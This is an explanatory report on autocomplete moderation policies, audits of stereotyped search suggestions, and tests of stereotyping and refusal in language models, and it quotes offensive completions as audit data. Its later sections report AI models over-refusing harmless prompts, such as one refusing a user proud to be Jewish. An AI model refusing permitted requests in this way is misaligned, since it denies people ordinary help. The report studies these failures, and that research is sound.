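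The third bars health claims that could be medically hazardous. Under the fourth, Google does not allow suggestions that people could read as accusing an individual or group of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established or expert evidence. In the Millbrook example, "millbrook bridge sabotage" names no culprit, but "millbrook mayor blew up bridge" would fall under this rule. So would a conspiracy theory that blames an ethnic group for an epidemic.

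The fourth rule, unlike the rules on names and elections, depends on evidence. If a court had convicted the mayor of the bombing, this rule would no longer bar the suggestion. The rule on names still might, because the accusation would remain disparaging. Google could then use its exception for content that helps people understand current events. Other exceptions cover artistic, educational, historical and scientific material. The published text does not make clear which rule should take precedence.

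Piracy is not among the rules on the current page, though Google still gave it as a reason for removal in 2018.

### Did each rule follow a scandal?

Only one of the four main changes has dates that support a cycle in which the press finds an awful suggestion, Google removes it, and Google adopts a general rule once the removals become embarrassing.

| Rule | What preceded it | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
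| Piracy terms, January 2011 | Pressure from copyright owners | General rule first, more terms added later |
| Disparaging terms beside names, 2016 | Complaints about hurtful suggestions | Rule first, public dispute afterwards |
| Wider hate and violence rules, April 2018 | Press reports from December 2016 onwards | Individual removals first, general rule about 16 months later |
| Election claims, September 2020 | Complaints of bias and an approaching election | Rule first, before the vote |

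Even the 2018 change fits imperfectly. The old policy already covered religion and gender, so Google needed a better filter, not new wording, to remove "are jews evil" or "are women evil". The new wording was more useful for cases such as praise for Hitler or insults to feminists. Press reports had exposed both filter failures and gaps in the policy, but a policy change could directly fix only the gaps.

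The health rule and the rule on malevolent acts are harder to place because Google's page does not date them. The rule on names is also less clear than the table suggests. Although complaints came first, Google may have made individual removals that nobody reported. The dates do show that Google did not act only after bad press. Commercial pressure led to the piracy rule, and Google introduced the election rule to try to prevent trouble.

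### What other search engines disclose

Microsoft has published much less about Bing. In 2013 it said that it filtered spam and detected "adult or offensive content". In its March 2025 account of how Bing works, Microsoft describes automatic and manual measures to keep people from being led unexpectedly to harmful, offensive or misleading content, but it does not list forbidden subjects as Google does.

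Microsoft's *Report September 2025* (2025), on Bing's measures against disinformation, describes another test, based on where a suggestion leads. Bing tries not to show suggestions that could take users to "low authority" pages. It judges a page's authority by factors such as who links to it, whether it uses name-calling, how well it separates fact from opinion, and whether it is open about who owns it. This test could block an innocently worded suggestion that leads to propaganda, but it would not by itself block an insulting suggestion that leads to a good encyclopedia article.

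Bing has also removed suggestions after bad press. In October 2018 the website How-To Geek found racist suggestions for "black people are" and other prefixes, even with Bing's adult-content filter on. Yahoo showed them too. Microsoft removed the examples and said it would act whenever it became aware of a problem, according to Engadget's *Bing and Yahoo were suggesting offensive search terms* (2018). Microsoft did not publish a rule comparable to Google's 2018 policy when it removed them.

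General wording also makes unexplained suppression hard to challenge. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) reported that Bing was withholding suggestions for politically sensitive Chinese names from users in North America. Microsoft's description of harmful, offensive or misleading content does not obviously explain this. An outsider can at least compare a suggestion missing from Google with a written rule.

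Yahoo and DuckDuckGo disclose even less about suppression. Yahoo's *Search Assist* (2019), a page for business partners, promotes suggestions as a way to increase the number of searches by about 3 percent and does not mention removals. DuckDuckGo's help page *How do I turn off autocomplete?* explains how to switch suggestions off. Its safety statement covers search results and AI features but not suggestions.

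YouTube relies on Google's policies and tells users a little more about how they apply. According to YouTube's *Find videos faster*, a term might produce no suggestions because it is unpopular or too new, because users have reported it, or because it breaks Google's autocomplete policies. YouTube separately mentions a rule for insulting or sensitive terms that appear with a name. A user who sees an empty list still cannot tell which reason applies.

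Few public tests have compared the results of these different approaches. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, collected suggestions about seven people and five groups, in three languages, from the four search engines with more than 1 percent of the European market. Yahoo gave far more inappropriate suggestions than the other three. Among queries that returned suggestions, Bing gave more slanderous ones than Google. Only Google seemed to block suggestions for some groups that face discrimination. This is consistent with its more detailed hate policy, but a detailed policy and a better filter could both result from spending more money on the problem.

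### The same categories in AI-written answers

Microsoft runs autocomplete and AI-written answers in the same search engine, so its documents show how the concerns change from one to the other. The answers come partly from OpenAI's language models. Microsoft gives examples of problematic text that such models might produce, and most of these examples have a counterpart in Google's autocomplete policies.

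| Google's autocomplete rules | Closest example in Microsoft's list for AI-written text |
|---|---|
| Hateful content | Hateful speech |
| Violence and gore | Violence, graphic content |
| Dangerous content | Self-harm, text related to illegal activities |
| Piracy terms (in the 2018 policy) | Intellectual property |
| Hazardous health claims | Inaccurate information |
| Claims about how to vote | Inaccurate information |
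| Support for or opposition to a party | None |
| Disparaging terms beside a person's name | None |
| Unsupported accusations of serious malevolent acts | Inaccurate information, if the accusation is false |

Microsoft offers these categories as examples, so it may also suppress content that they don't cover. Its list still differs in having a broad entry for inaccurate information. Google can suppress both the claim that people can vote by phone and the claim that they can't, without finding out which is true. A language model asked whether a person can vote by phone has to answer correctly, decline, or send the user elsewhere. When Microsoft's system flags a likely problem, it may withhold the answer, change the subject, or direct the user to ordinary search results.

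DuckDuckGo takes its categories from the law. In its *Online Safety Statement*, the company says it uses classifiers and keyword blocklists to keep its AI features from linking to illegal content and content harmful to children. British and Australian law defines the latter to include pornography, encouragement of suicide or eating disorders, bullying, hate and dangerous stunts. The bullying category could cover some abuse of a named person, but election claims and unsupported accusations against adults are not separate categories.

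Google's rule on names protects people without requiring anyone to investigate what they did. Neither Microsoft nor DuckDuckGo lists a similar rule for AI-written text, and a strict one would prevent a model from answering ordinary questions about a politician's criminal record. If a model falsely calls someone a murderer, the main protection among Microsoft's categories is the one for inaccurate information, which works only if the system can tell that the accusation is false.

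## Whom does the moderation of suggestions protect?

Google's hate policy is written to protect everyone, but researchers who tested Google in the early 2020s found that it heavily moderated suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and moderated those about age and gender much less. It also moderated suggestions in English more than those in southern European and Balkan languages.

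These researchers worked from audits, in which an outsider sends a system many planned inputs and records the outputs. They had no access to Google's filters or query log.

### How an audit works

An auditor of autocomplete combines the opening of a question with a list of group names to make prefixes that call for an adjective, such as "why are women so", "why are Buddhists so" and "why are teenagers so". A program submits each prefix and saves the suggestions. The auditor then sorts the suggestions by topic, such as looks or intelligence, marks each as positive, neutral or negative, and counts the prefixes that returned nothing.

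Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, entered five slightly different wordings of a question about 382 groups into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They collected roughly 2,000 stereotypes about 274 of the groups. None of the engines suggested any about LGBTQ+ people. Longer prefixes produced few suggestions, which may be why later audits kept to the same short question.

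An audit that enters "why are women so" will find more stereotypes than one that enters only "women", because the longer phrase implies that women share some trait. Researchers can use audits with leading questions like this to compare groups or search engines, but not to estimate how often ordinary users see a stereotype.

The percentage of suggestions that are negative can also mislead when one engine suppresses more than another. Suppose one search engine shows 100 suggestions about ten groups, and 50 are negative. A stricter one shows none for eight of the groups and 20 for the other two, 12 of them negative. The stricter engine has a higher negative share, 60 percent against 50, although it shows about a quarter as many negative suggestions.

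A simple count also gives the first and last suggestions equal weight, though users are more likely to notice the first. *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (2026) therefore accounts for how high in the list and how often a word appears. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) uses suggestions as new queries to find others that users might see as they reword a search.

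### What an empty list can mean

An empty list of suggestions may mean that the search engine suppressed them, or that too few people had searched for anything similar. An auditor usually can't tell which, but in the dispute over "Crooked Hillary", Google's own search data ruled out a lack of searches.

*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) found missing suggestions that may have had two different causes, few searches and deliberate moderation. Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, returned no suggestions for boomers, hipsters and blondes, probably because few people in China search for those groups. Google returned none for homeless people and Black Americans, although English speakers certainly search for them. Liu and colleagues think Google was avoiding stereotypes in those cases, which is likely but a guess.

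Most auditors also remove personalisation, the effect of a user's past searches on the suggestions. Kayser-Bril, for example, sent his queries from a clean browser through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from. This makes the test fair, but it records only the suggestions shown to someone with no search history. Someone who often searches for hostile material about a group might get worse suggestions, and these audits would not detect them.

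Location seems to matter less, at least within one country. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, compared New Jersey with four other American states and found that 87 to 97 percent of suggestions matched. Baidu's results for Liu and colleagues were the same in China, Italy and Singapore.

### Before the filters tightened

Paul Baker and Amanda Potts, linguists at Lancaster University, published an early large audit of Google in 2013. They combined question words with the names of identity groups and collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 groups. Baker (2013) reports in *In the press* that the most negative stereotypes were about male, black and gay people. For "why do gay", Google's suggestions included "men have high voices" and "men lisp".

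Baker and Potts also tried the word "people" as a control. It drew proportionally more negative questions than any of the groups, mostly about why people hurt each other, according to Cision's *Don’t be Evil?*, the publisher's announcement of the study. People often search for explanations of bad behaviour, whoever is responsible, so a high share of negative questions is weak evidence of prejudice against a group. The content of the questions is better evidence, because some questions, such as why members of a group lisp, are not asked about people in general.

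Some newspapers reported that Google was making its users racist. In *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), a post for CASS, her and Baker's research centre, Potts objected that the study had not tested any effect on users. She wrote that, if anything, users had made Google racist. She and Baker wanted Google to let people flag offensive suggestions, but Google did not add this option until 2017.

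The general public heard about the problem later in 2013 through an advertising campaign by UN Women (2013), the United Nations agency for women's rights. Its posters showed women's mouths covered by the text of real Google searches from 9 March that year, which began with phrases such as "women should" and "women cannot". According to *Sexist search engines?* (Taube, 2013), people shared the posters several million times. So many people then tried the search themselves that "women should" was briefly among the most common queries in the United States. Because autocomplete learns from queries, the protest may have reinforced the suggestions it criticised.

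*‘Women Should Be Submissive’, and Other Google Autocomplete Suggestions* (2013) reports what Google suggested when contributors to the website Global Voices typed the same or similar openings in 12 languages in October 2013. In Chile, Google completed "women should not" with "work" and "drive". In Russia it suggested that women should not be believed, and in Italy that they should stay at home. The volunteers ran single searches, not a systematic sample, but they found insulting suggestions in nearly every language they tried.

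A reader replied that anyone who looks for negativity will find it, and that "women can" brought up "women can vote" and "women can have it all". Another reader answered that the German and Danish versions of "women can" had produced lists of things women cannot do. A third had found that in Portuguese the suggestions disappeared as soon as she typed anything after "mulher" ("woman"), even a space, while the word for man still brought up suggestions. Google may have blocked "mulher" to keep out pornography, but neither she nor Global Voices could check.

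### Which groups Google protects

By the early 2020s the results looked different. In *Algorithmic probing*, Rogers (2023), a media researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reran offensive Google queries that journalists and earlier researchers had made public. He found heavy moderation of religion, ethnicity and sexuality, with some gaps. Google had not moderated stereotypes about old age or about which jobs suit men and women. It moderated English more than southern European and Balkan languages.

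This method probably makes Google's moderation look better than it is. Rogers repeated queries whose suggestions had already embarrassed the company, and Google had more reason to fix those than equally bad suggestions nobody had reported. The gaps he found are more significant because they remained even among these publicised cases.

A second audit, *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023), did not depend on publicised cases. It compared how Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo handled derogatory stereotypes about social groups. Their talk from the same year, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, outlines the method, which inserts about 150 group names from eight categories into "Why are [group] so". The search engines moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups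 and peoples heavily, and those about age and gender less. The less moderated categories contained derogatory stereotypes, so a lack of anything to remove does not fully explain the lighter moderation.

In the talk's examples, the two stricter search engines, Google and DuckDuckGo, suggested "sensitive" and "controlling" for women and "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men. Yahoo allowed stereotypes in most categories and completed "why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich". Yahoo had also done worst in Kayser-Bril's audit, which used different queries, so its poor result is probably not due to the choice of prefix.

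Male, black and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes in Baker and Potts's audit. Ten years later, Google was heavily moderating suggestions about ethnicity and sexual orientation, but men were still in one of the least protected categories.

The same gap appears in suggestions about older people. Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in google's "autocomplete" Function*, entered 720 search terms about older men and women into the American version of Google. Suggestions about older men were mainly about romance and sexuality, while those about older women were mainly about bodily changes and sexual and reproductive health. Roy and Ayalon interpret this as stereotyping. But some of these suggestions might be useful to an older woman with a medical question, and sorting suggestions by topic does not separate useful ones from stereotypes.

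### When a search engine changes the question

Liu and colleagues repeated the "Why are [group] so" test in November 2023 with 146 groups, in English on Google and in Chinese on Baidu. Google gave no suggestions for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, but it gave some for 9 of 30 ethnic and regional groups and for about half of 47 nationalities. Baidu gave suggestions for every nationality, nearly all the ethnic and regional groups, and five of the seven sexual orientations.

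Counting only empty lists understates how much Baidu moderates questions about sexual orientation. It rarely returned an empty list for them, but Liu and colleagues found that none of its suggestions completed the question. For "Why are bisexual people so", Baidu offered "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?" Other suggestions kept the question but changed the group. For a question about schoolgirls, Baidu suggested "Why are teenagers so depressed?"

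Such mismatches made up 53 percent of Google's suggestions and 41 percent of Baidu's. They were especially common for politics and religion. A filter that removes direct completions and lets looser matches move up could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of direct completions. Liu and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rate the suggestions that completed the question. In every category with such suggestions, more than half were negative, except for nationality on Google. The shares were highest for age and gender. Google's suggestions for millennials included "soft" and "difficult to work with", and those for females included "emotional" and "materialistic". Baidu's suggestions for old people included "stubborn", "selfish" and "stupid". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings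 for Chinese may be less accurate. The question itself also invites complaints.

Small changes to a group's name could greatly affect the suggestions. Google returned none for "Asian kids", but "Asian parents" was among the three groups with the most, and its suggestions included "controlling", "harsh" and "judgemental". If Google suppressed suggestions for "Asian kids", its protection depended on the exact phrase and not on ethnicity as such.

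The wording of the question also affected which suggestions appeared. Liu and colleagues translated it into formal and conversational Chinese. Each version produced nearly 1,200 suggestions on Baidu, but only 579 appeared in both. An audit that used only one version would have missed about a third of the 1,776 different suggestions. Most audits in English use a single wording, or a few close variants, and may miss a similar share.

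### Race on YouTube

On YouTube, suggestions also reflect the videos people upload. In July and August 2023, Ha and colleagues tested YouTube's autocomplete with 84 prefixes for each of four racial groups, such as "can a black man" and "white girls should". They used a browser with no history, ran the test three times from five states, and removed duplicates and suggestions that did not refer to people.

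| Group | Prefixes with no relevant suggestion, out of 84 | Different suggestions collected |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 99 |
| Black | 49 | 95 |
| Asian | 67 | 37 |
| Hispanic | 77 | 10 |

The number for Hispanic people may be low because people more often type "Latino" or "Mexican", which the test did not include. Ha and colleagues mention this explanation, which is simpler than strong protection or neglect.

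White and black people drew almost the same number of suggestions, but the content differed. All the suggestions about hygiene, lack of money and inappropriate behaviour concerned black people, as did 9 of the 11 about aggression. One was "run like a black man is chasing you". Each of these categories has only four to eleven suggestions, so a few coding decisions could change the pattern.

Some of those decisions are open to dispute. Ha and colleagues placed "how often should a black man wash his hair" under hygiene and connected it to an old stereotype about dirtiness, but they acknowledge that black users may just want advice on caring for textured hair. To reduce such uncertainty, they looked at about ten of the top videos for each suggestion. "Black woman can't buy a dress" sounds like a jibe about poverty, but its top result was a video criticising a bridal shop's staff for treating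 a black customer worse than a white one. A user who only glances at the list would see only the apparent jibe.

YouTube suggested "do white lives matter", which echoes a slogan used against the Black Lives Matter movement, but suggested nothing comparable for Black Lives Matter. Ha and colleagues treat this as evidence that YouTube had removed the movement's slogan, though they could not confirm this from outside the company. If it had, a filter meant to prevent racial abuse removed that slogan and left the one used against the movement.

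The YouTube results seem worse than the findings about ethnicity on Google, but the two audits used different prefixes, so they don't show that YouTube's filter is weaker. Ha and colleagues call for a direct comparison of the two sites.

### Why are some groups better protected?

Press attention is the best-supported explanation, at least for individual removals. Hiemstra (2020) observes in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* that bad publicity will usually persuade Google to remove a suggestion, while similar ones stay. The timing of some removals supports this. The Markup (2020) found that Google's Keyword Planner, which proposes search terms to advertisers, returned mostly pornographic terms for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls", but nothing for "White girls". Soon after the reporters asked about this, Google appeared to have blocked every combination of a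 race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". Microsoft likewise told Kayser-Bril that it had acted on the suggestions his audit flagged.

But press attention does not explain why gender is among the less protected categories. The UN Women campaign was about gender and reached millions of people. Google also removed "are women evil" after a journalist reported it in 2016, yet in 2023 it still moderated gender less than religion. Publicity seems to get particular phrases removed without leading Google to moderate the whole category more strictly. Ha and colleagues, following Rogers, call for measures that go beyond such "quiet patches".

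There is less evidence that companies moderate suggestions to avoid legal risk. Leidinger and Rogers, in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, argue that the makers of language models have focused on harms that could make them legally liable and neglected social harms, and that search companies had done the same with autocomplete. Courts have made Google remove suggestions, but the French, Italian, German and Japanese cases that Hiemstra lists all involved a named person or organisation, such as a training company whose name Google completed with the French word for "scam".

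Those cases may help to explain Google's rule on names, but they do little to explain why religion gets more protection than age. Kayser-Bril describes the case that comes closest to a legal explanation for protecting a group. In 2012, after pressure from anti-racist organisations, Google agreed to stop suggesting that people were Jewish, though those suggestions were about individuals too.

The wording of Google's policy explains even less. Neither the old list of protected groups nor the general ban that replaced it in 2018 gave age or gender weaker protection than other categories. DuckDuckGo also moderates heavily but has no comparable published policy.

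How staff apply the policy could still matter. A reviewer who has to decide what people would reasonably see as prejudiced may remove "cheap" after "Jews" but keep "sensitive" after "women" as a mild generalisation. This would fit the audits well, but Google has not published the decisions needed to test it.

Search engines might also moderate some groups less to avoid losing everyday suggestions. In their talk, Leidinger and Rogers describe one of the two stricter search engines as bluntly suppressing whole lists for religion, sexual orientation, political groups and peoples. Doing this for "women", "men" or "children" would remove many more everyday suggestions, such as those about clothes, health and schools. A company that relies on blocking group names would then have good reason to leave the most common names unblocked, though no audit has tested this idea.

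The gap between languages has no well-supported explanation either. Google probably has more labelled examples and more reviewers for English. Journalists also write more about English suggestions, so Google hears about more of the bad ones. Rogers's comparison covers only part of Europe, and *Algorithmic power and African indigenous languages* notes a lack of research on how predictive tools such as autocomplete work in African languages.

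## Do language models show the same gaps?

Language models show some of the same gaps as search engines, along with others of their own. In 2024, Leidinger and Rogers gave seven chat models unfinished questions about social groups, like those they had earlier typed into search engines. The models refused most often when the questions were about ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and least often when they were about religions. Search engines moderate all three heavily.

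Newer, stronger models have since replaced all seven. Researchers seldom see open insults from these models, but they still find stereotypes when they compare thousands of answers.

In 2021, Choenni and colleagues collected stereotypes from search suggestions and checked how many also appeared in the predictions of early language models. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, which builds on their method, reports that the stereotypes in a model changed when developers trained it further on new text.

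DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) compared Google's suggestions with text from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Analysts sorted 1,645 completions by hand and judged 44 percent of GPT-3's and 30 percent of Google's negative. Both did worst on sexuality and best on religion. GPT-3 came with a warning about contentious text but no filter for bias, so the analysts were comparing an almost unmoderated model with a moderated search engine. They probably understated the difference, because they had to leave out many prompts for which Google showed no suggestions, and Google may have moderated those most strictly.

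### The autocomplete test on chat models

Leidinger and Rogers chose open models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The prompts joined twelve question openings, such as "Why are", "What do" and "How should", to the names of more than 170 groups. A model might receive only "Why are older women". The researchers kept the first 20 tokens of each reply, about 15 words, and measured four things.

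The refusal rate is the share of replies that open with one of a long list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Toxicity is the number of remaining replies that a classifier flags as hateful, abusive or disrespectful, including politely worded ones. Sentiment measures how positive the wording is, from 0 to 100. Regard measures how favourably the reply presents the group, on the same scale, since positive wording can still belittle someone.

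The table gives the refusal rates and the number of toxic replies from the main test, and the number of toxic replies from two variations on it. Each count is out of about 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate | Toxic replies | Toxic replies with a safety instruction | Toxic replies without the chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72% | 1 | 2 | 136 |
| Mistral | 62% | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40% | 1 | 8 | 106 |
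| Zephyr | 18% | 6 | 7 | 146 |
| Sailor | 8% | 12 | 60 | 148 |
| Starling | 7% | 0 | 1 | 155 |
| Falcon | 0% | 162 | 222 | 90 |

A model can avoid toxic replies without refusing many questions. In the main test, Llama-2 and Starling both produced almost no toxic replies, but Llama-2 refused ten times as often as Starling. Starling answered most of the questions and had the highest sentiment and regard scores of the seven models.

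Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful requests. They found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41 percent of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 12 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures.

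The refusal rates in the table are also rough. The list of phrases includes "Good question" and "I'm happy to help", which could begin a real answer. Leidinger and Rogers therefore ran a second classifier based on a reply's meaning. It put Mistral's refusal rate at 37 percent instead of 62, and Falcon's at 29 percent instead of zero. Falcon sometimes completed a question with a stereotype and then added an apology. For example, it continued "Why do Black women" with "are so angry?" and then output a statement that it could not respond. The phrase list misses such replies because the apology comes second.

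### Which groups did the models protect?

The next table compares the search audit's findings with the average refusal rates of all seven models. The last column covers only Falcon because the other six models combined produced just 26 toxic replies in the main test.

| Category | Moderation by search engines | Average refusal rate of the models | Falcon's toxic replies per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
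| Ethnic groups | Heavy | 40% | 12.5 |
| Sexual orientation | Heavy | 30% | 11.7 |
| Gender | Lighter | 27% | 6.2 |
| Age | Lighter | 26% | 5.3 |
| Political groups | Heavy | 21% | 4.2 |
| Religion | Heavy | 17% | 3.8 |

Questions about religion had the lowest refusal rate, but the replies had some of the highest regard scores and few were toxic. The models mostly answered these questions politely, so the low refusal rate is not necessarily a gap in protection.

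Leidinger and Rogers were surprised that prompts about ethnic groups and sexual orientation drew so many toxic replies, given how carefully search engines treat both. But the category totals they report in the text cover only Falcon, so in the main test this finding depends largely on one model. The classifier may also inflate the counts, since such programs tend to flag text merely for mentioning certain identities.

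Averages for a whole category can also hide large differences within it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three larger models for openly harmful text about 41 groups, such as a blog post arguing that a nationality does not deserve healthcare. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about other religious groups, and refused requests about Taoists least often. Two of the three also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women. This is closer to the pattern in search, where companies have reacted most to abuse of particular groups.

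This kind of protection can also hinder the people it is meant for. When Al Hasan and Biswas gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, it refused 16 percent of them. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report weak protection for disabled people, a category that Leidinger and Rogers did not test. The evidence varies by model. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study. Llama-3.1-8B's highest rate was 0.2 percent, for women.

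### People who belong to two groups

Google seems especially cautious when a prompt names two identities at once. DisinfoLab noticed that Google offered suggestions for "can women" but none for "can black women".

Some chat models did the opposite. In Leidinger and Rogers's test, the models generally refused more often for women than for men. When the prompt also mentioned race, five of the seven refused more often for Black men than for Black women. The researchers conclude that combined identities attract disproportionate stereotyping. But most of the figures they give for this are refusal rates, and a model that refuses less often does not necessarily stereotype more.

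Khorramrouz and Levy found a smaller problem when the request was openly harmful. When they paired a group that the models often refused to attack with one that the models refused to attack less often, the refusal rate for the pair was usually close to that of the better protected group.

Bias can also appear when nobody mentions a group. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, asked five older models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, for 500,000 short stories. The prompts gave no race, gender or sexuality, so the researchers inferred these from the characters' names and pronouns. In stories about work, Asian women's share of subordinate roles, such as a patient in need of care, was nearly four times their share of dominant roles. Counting refusals would not reveal this bias, because the models had no reason to refuse such harmless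 requests.

### Did a safety instruction help?

Developers can place a standing instruction, called a system prompt, ahead of everything the user writes. Leidinger and Rogers repeated their test with a system prompt that told the models to be respectful and fair and to avoid prejudiced content. Their figures show that toxic replies rose from 188 to 303 across the seven models and fell only for Mistral, from 6 to 3. They write, however, that the prompt reduced toxic replies for every model except Sailor and Falcon.

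Most of that rise came from Falcon and Sailor. Llama-2, Starling and Zephyr each gave one more toxic reply, which could easily be chance. Refusals rose to 99 percent for Llama-2 but fell for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr, perhaps because the instruction also told the models to be useful.

The instruction did improve regard for five of the seven models, meaning their replies were more favourable to the groups. Leidinger and Rogers still advise developers not to rely on such an instruction to solve the problem.

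### What happened without the chat format?

In another variation, Leidinger and Rogers gave the models only the words of the prompt, without the dialogue format that chat models normally receive. Nothing then indicates that someone is asking a question, so a model continues "Why are older women" as it might continue a line on a web page, much as autocomplete would.

Llama-2's toxic replies rose from 1 to 136 and Starling's from 0 to 155, or roughly 7 percent of prompts. Llama-2's sentiment score fell from 91 to 47. Refusal rates dropped below 20 percent in nearly every category. Llama-2, the most cautious model in the main test, now completed "Why are Muslims" with "so violent". Adding the safety instruction made the results worse for every model except Mistral, possibly because the models treated it as more text to continue.

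Leidinger and Rogers report a large increase for all the models, but Falcon's toxic replies fell from 162 to 90. Falcon's developers had not trained it with a chat format, so it received bare text in both tests and its counts should have been similar. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a difference of 72, so something else in the set-up may have changed. The other six models each gained more than 100 toxic replies, so the main finding probably holds.

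These results suggest that the models had learned to be careful only in conversation. Someone using a chat service can't remove the chat format, because the company's software adds it. But a developer who runs an open model can leave it out, perhaps to generate search suggestions. An autocomplete filter doesn't have this weakness because it checks the finished suggestion, however the system produced it. None of the newer audits described below repeats the test, so current models may behave differently.

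### Baidu's suggestions and its language model

Members of the team that compared Google with Baidu later compared Baidu's autocomplete with two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. For *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, they replaced the mostly American list of groups with 240 that matter in Chinese society, such as people from Shanghai, hepatitis B patients and graduates of less prestigious universities. In June 2024, they gave all three systems six versions of "Why are [group] so".

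The researchers discarded about 72 percent of Baidu's suggestions because they changed the question or left out the group. The language models nearly always did as asked, and the researchers excluded refusals or disclaimers from only 14 of the 1,440 queries to Ernie and 9 of those to Qwen. They had told the models to act as sentence-completion assistants and return ten endings in a fixed data format, which may have made refusals less likely.

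Qwen gave a median of 38 different completions per group, compared with 12 for Baidu. Some of the models' answers were also more negative and offensive than Baidu's, according to the summary in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues, 2025). A company can therefore run a restrained autocomplete alongside a much less restrained language model.

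Nakanishi and colleagues ran a similar test in Japanese on three open models. LLM-jp was built for Japanese but was evidently no safer in it than the other two. It refused 0.3 percent of prompts, compared with 12 percent for Google's Gemma and 29 percent for a version of Qwen, and gave more toxic and negative answers than either.

### Stereotypes in newer models

By 2026 the best commercial models scored almost perfectly on older bias tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 percent on BBQ, a widely used set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) suspected that such tests measure whether a model can recognise stereotypes, not whether it writes them.

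Researchers asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model invented everything else. Other language models then recorded the character's remaining traits.

The researchers looked for traits that became at least twice as common when the prompt specified another trait. Suppose 4 percent of all characters work in finance, but 12 percent of the Jewish characters do. Working in finance is three times as common among the Jewish characters, so the pair counts as an association if the result is also statistically significant. A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged which associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

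Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect this kind of harm, because there is nothing wrong with a single story about a Jewish banker. In autocomplete, a moderator can usually see the stereotype in the suggestion itself.

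Le Jeune and colleagues also tested two instructions. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, but forbidding stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, so the wording of an instruction may matter more than the good intentions behind it.

The gaps among groups only partly match those in autocomplete. When the models rated the same associations, they rated stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful than the British panel did. Age is thus a weak point in both technologies. The models rated stereotypes about gender, which search engines moderate lightly, as slightly more harmful than the panel did. The differences were at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the panel was 90 percent white.

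English also did not have the clear advantage it has in Google's autocomplete. The number of harmful associations varied only modestly by language, although the stereotypes changed. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. British judges may have missed some local stereotypes, so the true numbers for other languages could be higher.

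*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) did find a difference in favour of English. Six older models chose ten times between a stereotype and its opposite in sentences based on Reddit posts. Their choices were less lopsided in English than in Spanish, French or German, and most lopsided for religion. But the posts differed between languages, and a model that always rejects the stereotype scores as high as one that always chooses it.

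### Did developers put legal risk first?

Leidinger and Rogers claim that developers prioritize avoiding legal liability over preventing stereotyping. As evidence, they cite Meta's safety training for Llama-2, which focused on crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified medical or legal advice. They also note that developers used to publish bias scores with new models, such as GPT-3, but seldom did so after ChatGPT appeared.

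*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) supports the second point. It found that developers' reporting on bias declined from one release to the next, while sensitive content received the most attention in evaluations.

Neither study establishes a legal motive. A chatbot that encourages self-harm badly damages a company's reputation whether or not anyone sues. Meta's category of hateful activities included discrimination, and if Meta had ignored social harms, Llama-2 would probably not have refused 84 percent of the prompts about ethnic groups. Developers may also report fewer bias scores because buyers learn little from a test on which every leading model scores nearly 100 percent. The evidence better supports a simpler claim, that developers have paid more attention to open abuse, which is also easier to measure, than to subtle stereotypes.

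### How much can fifteen words show?

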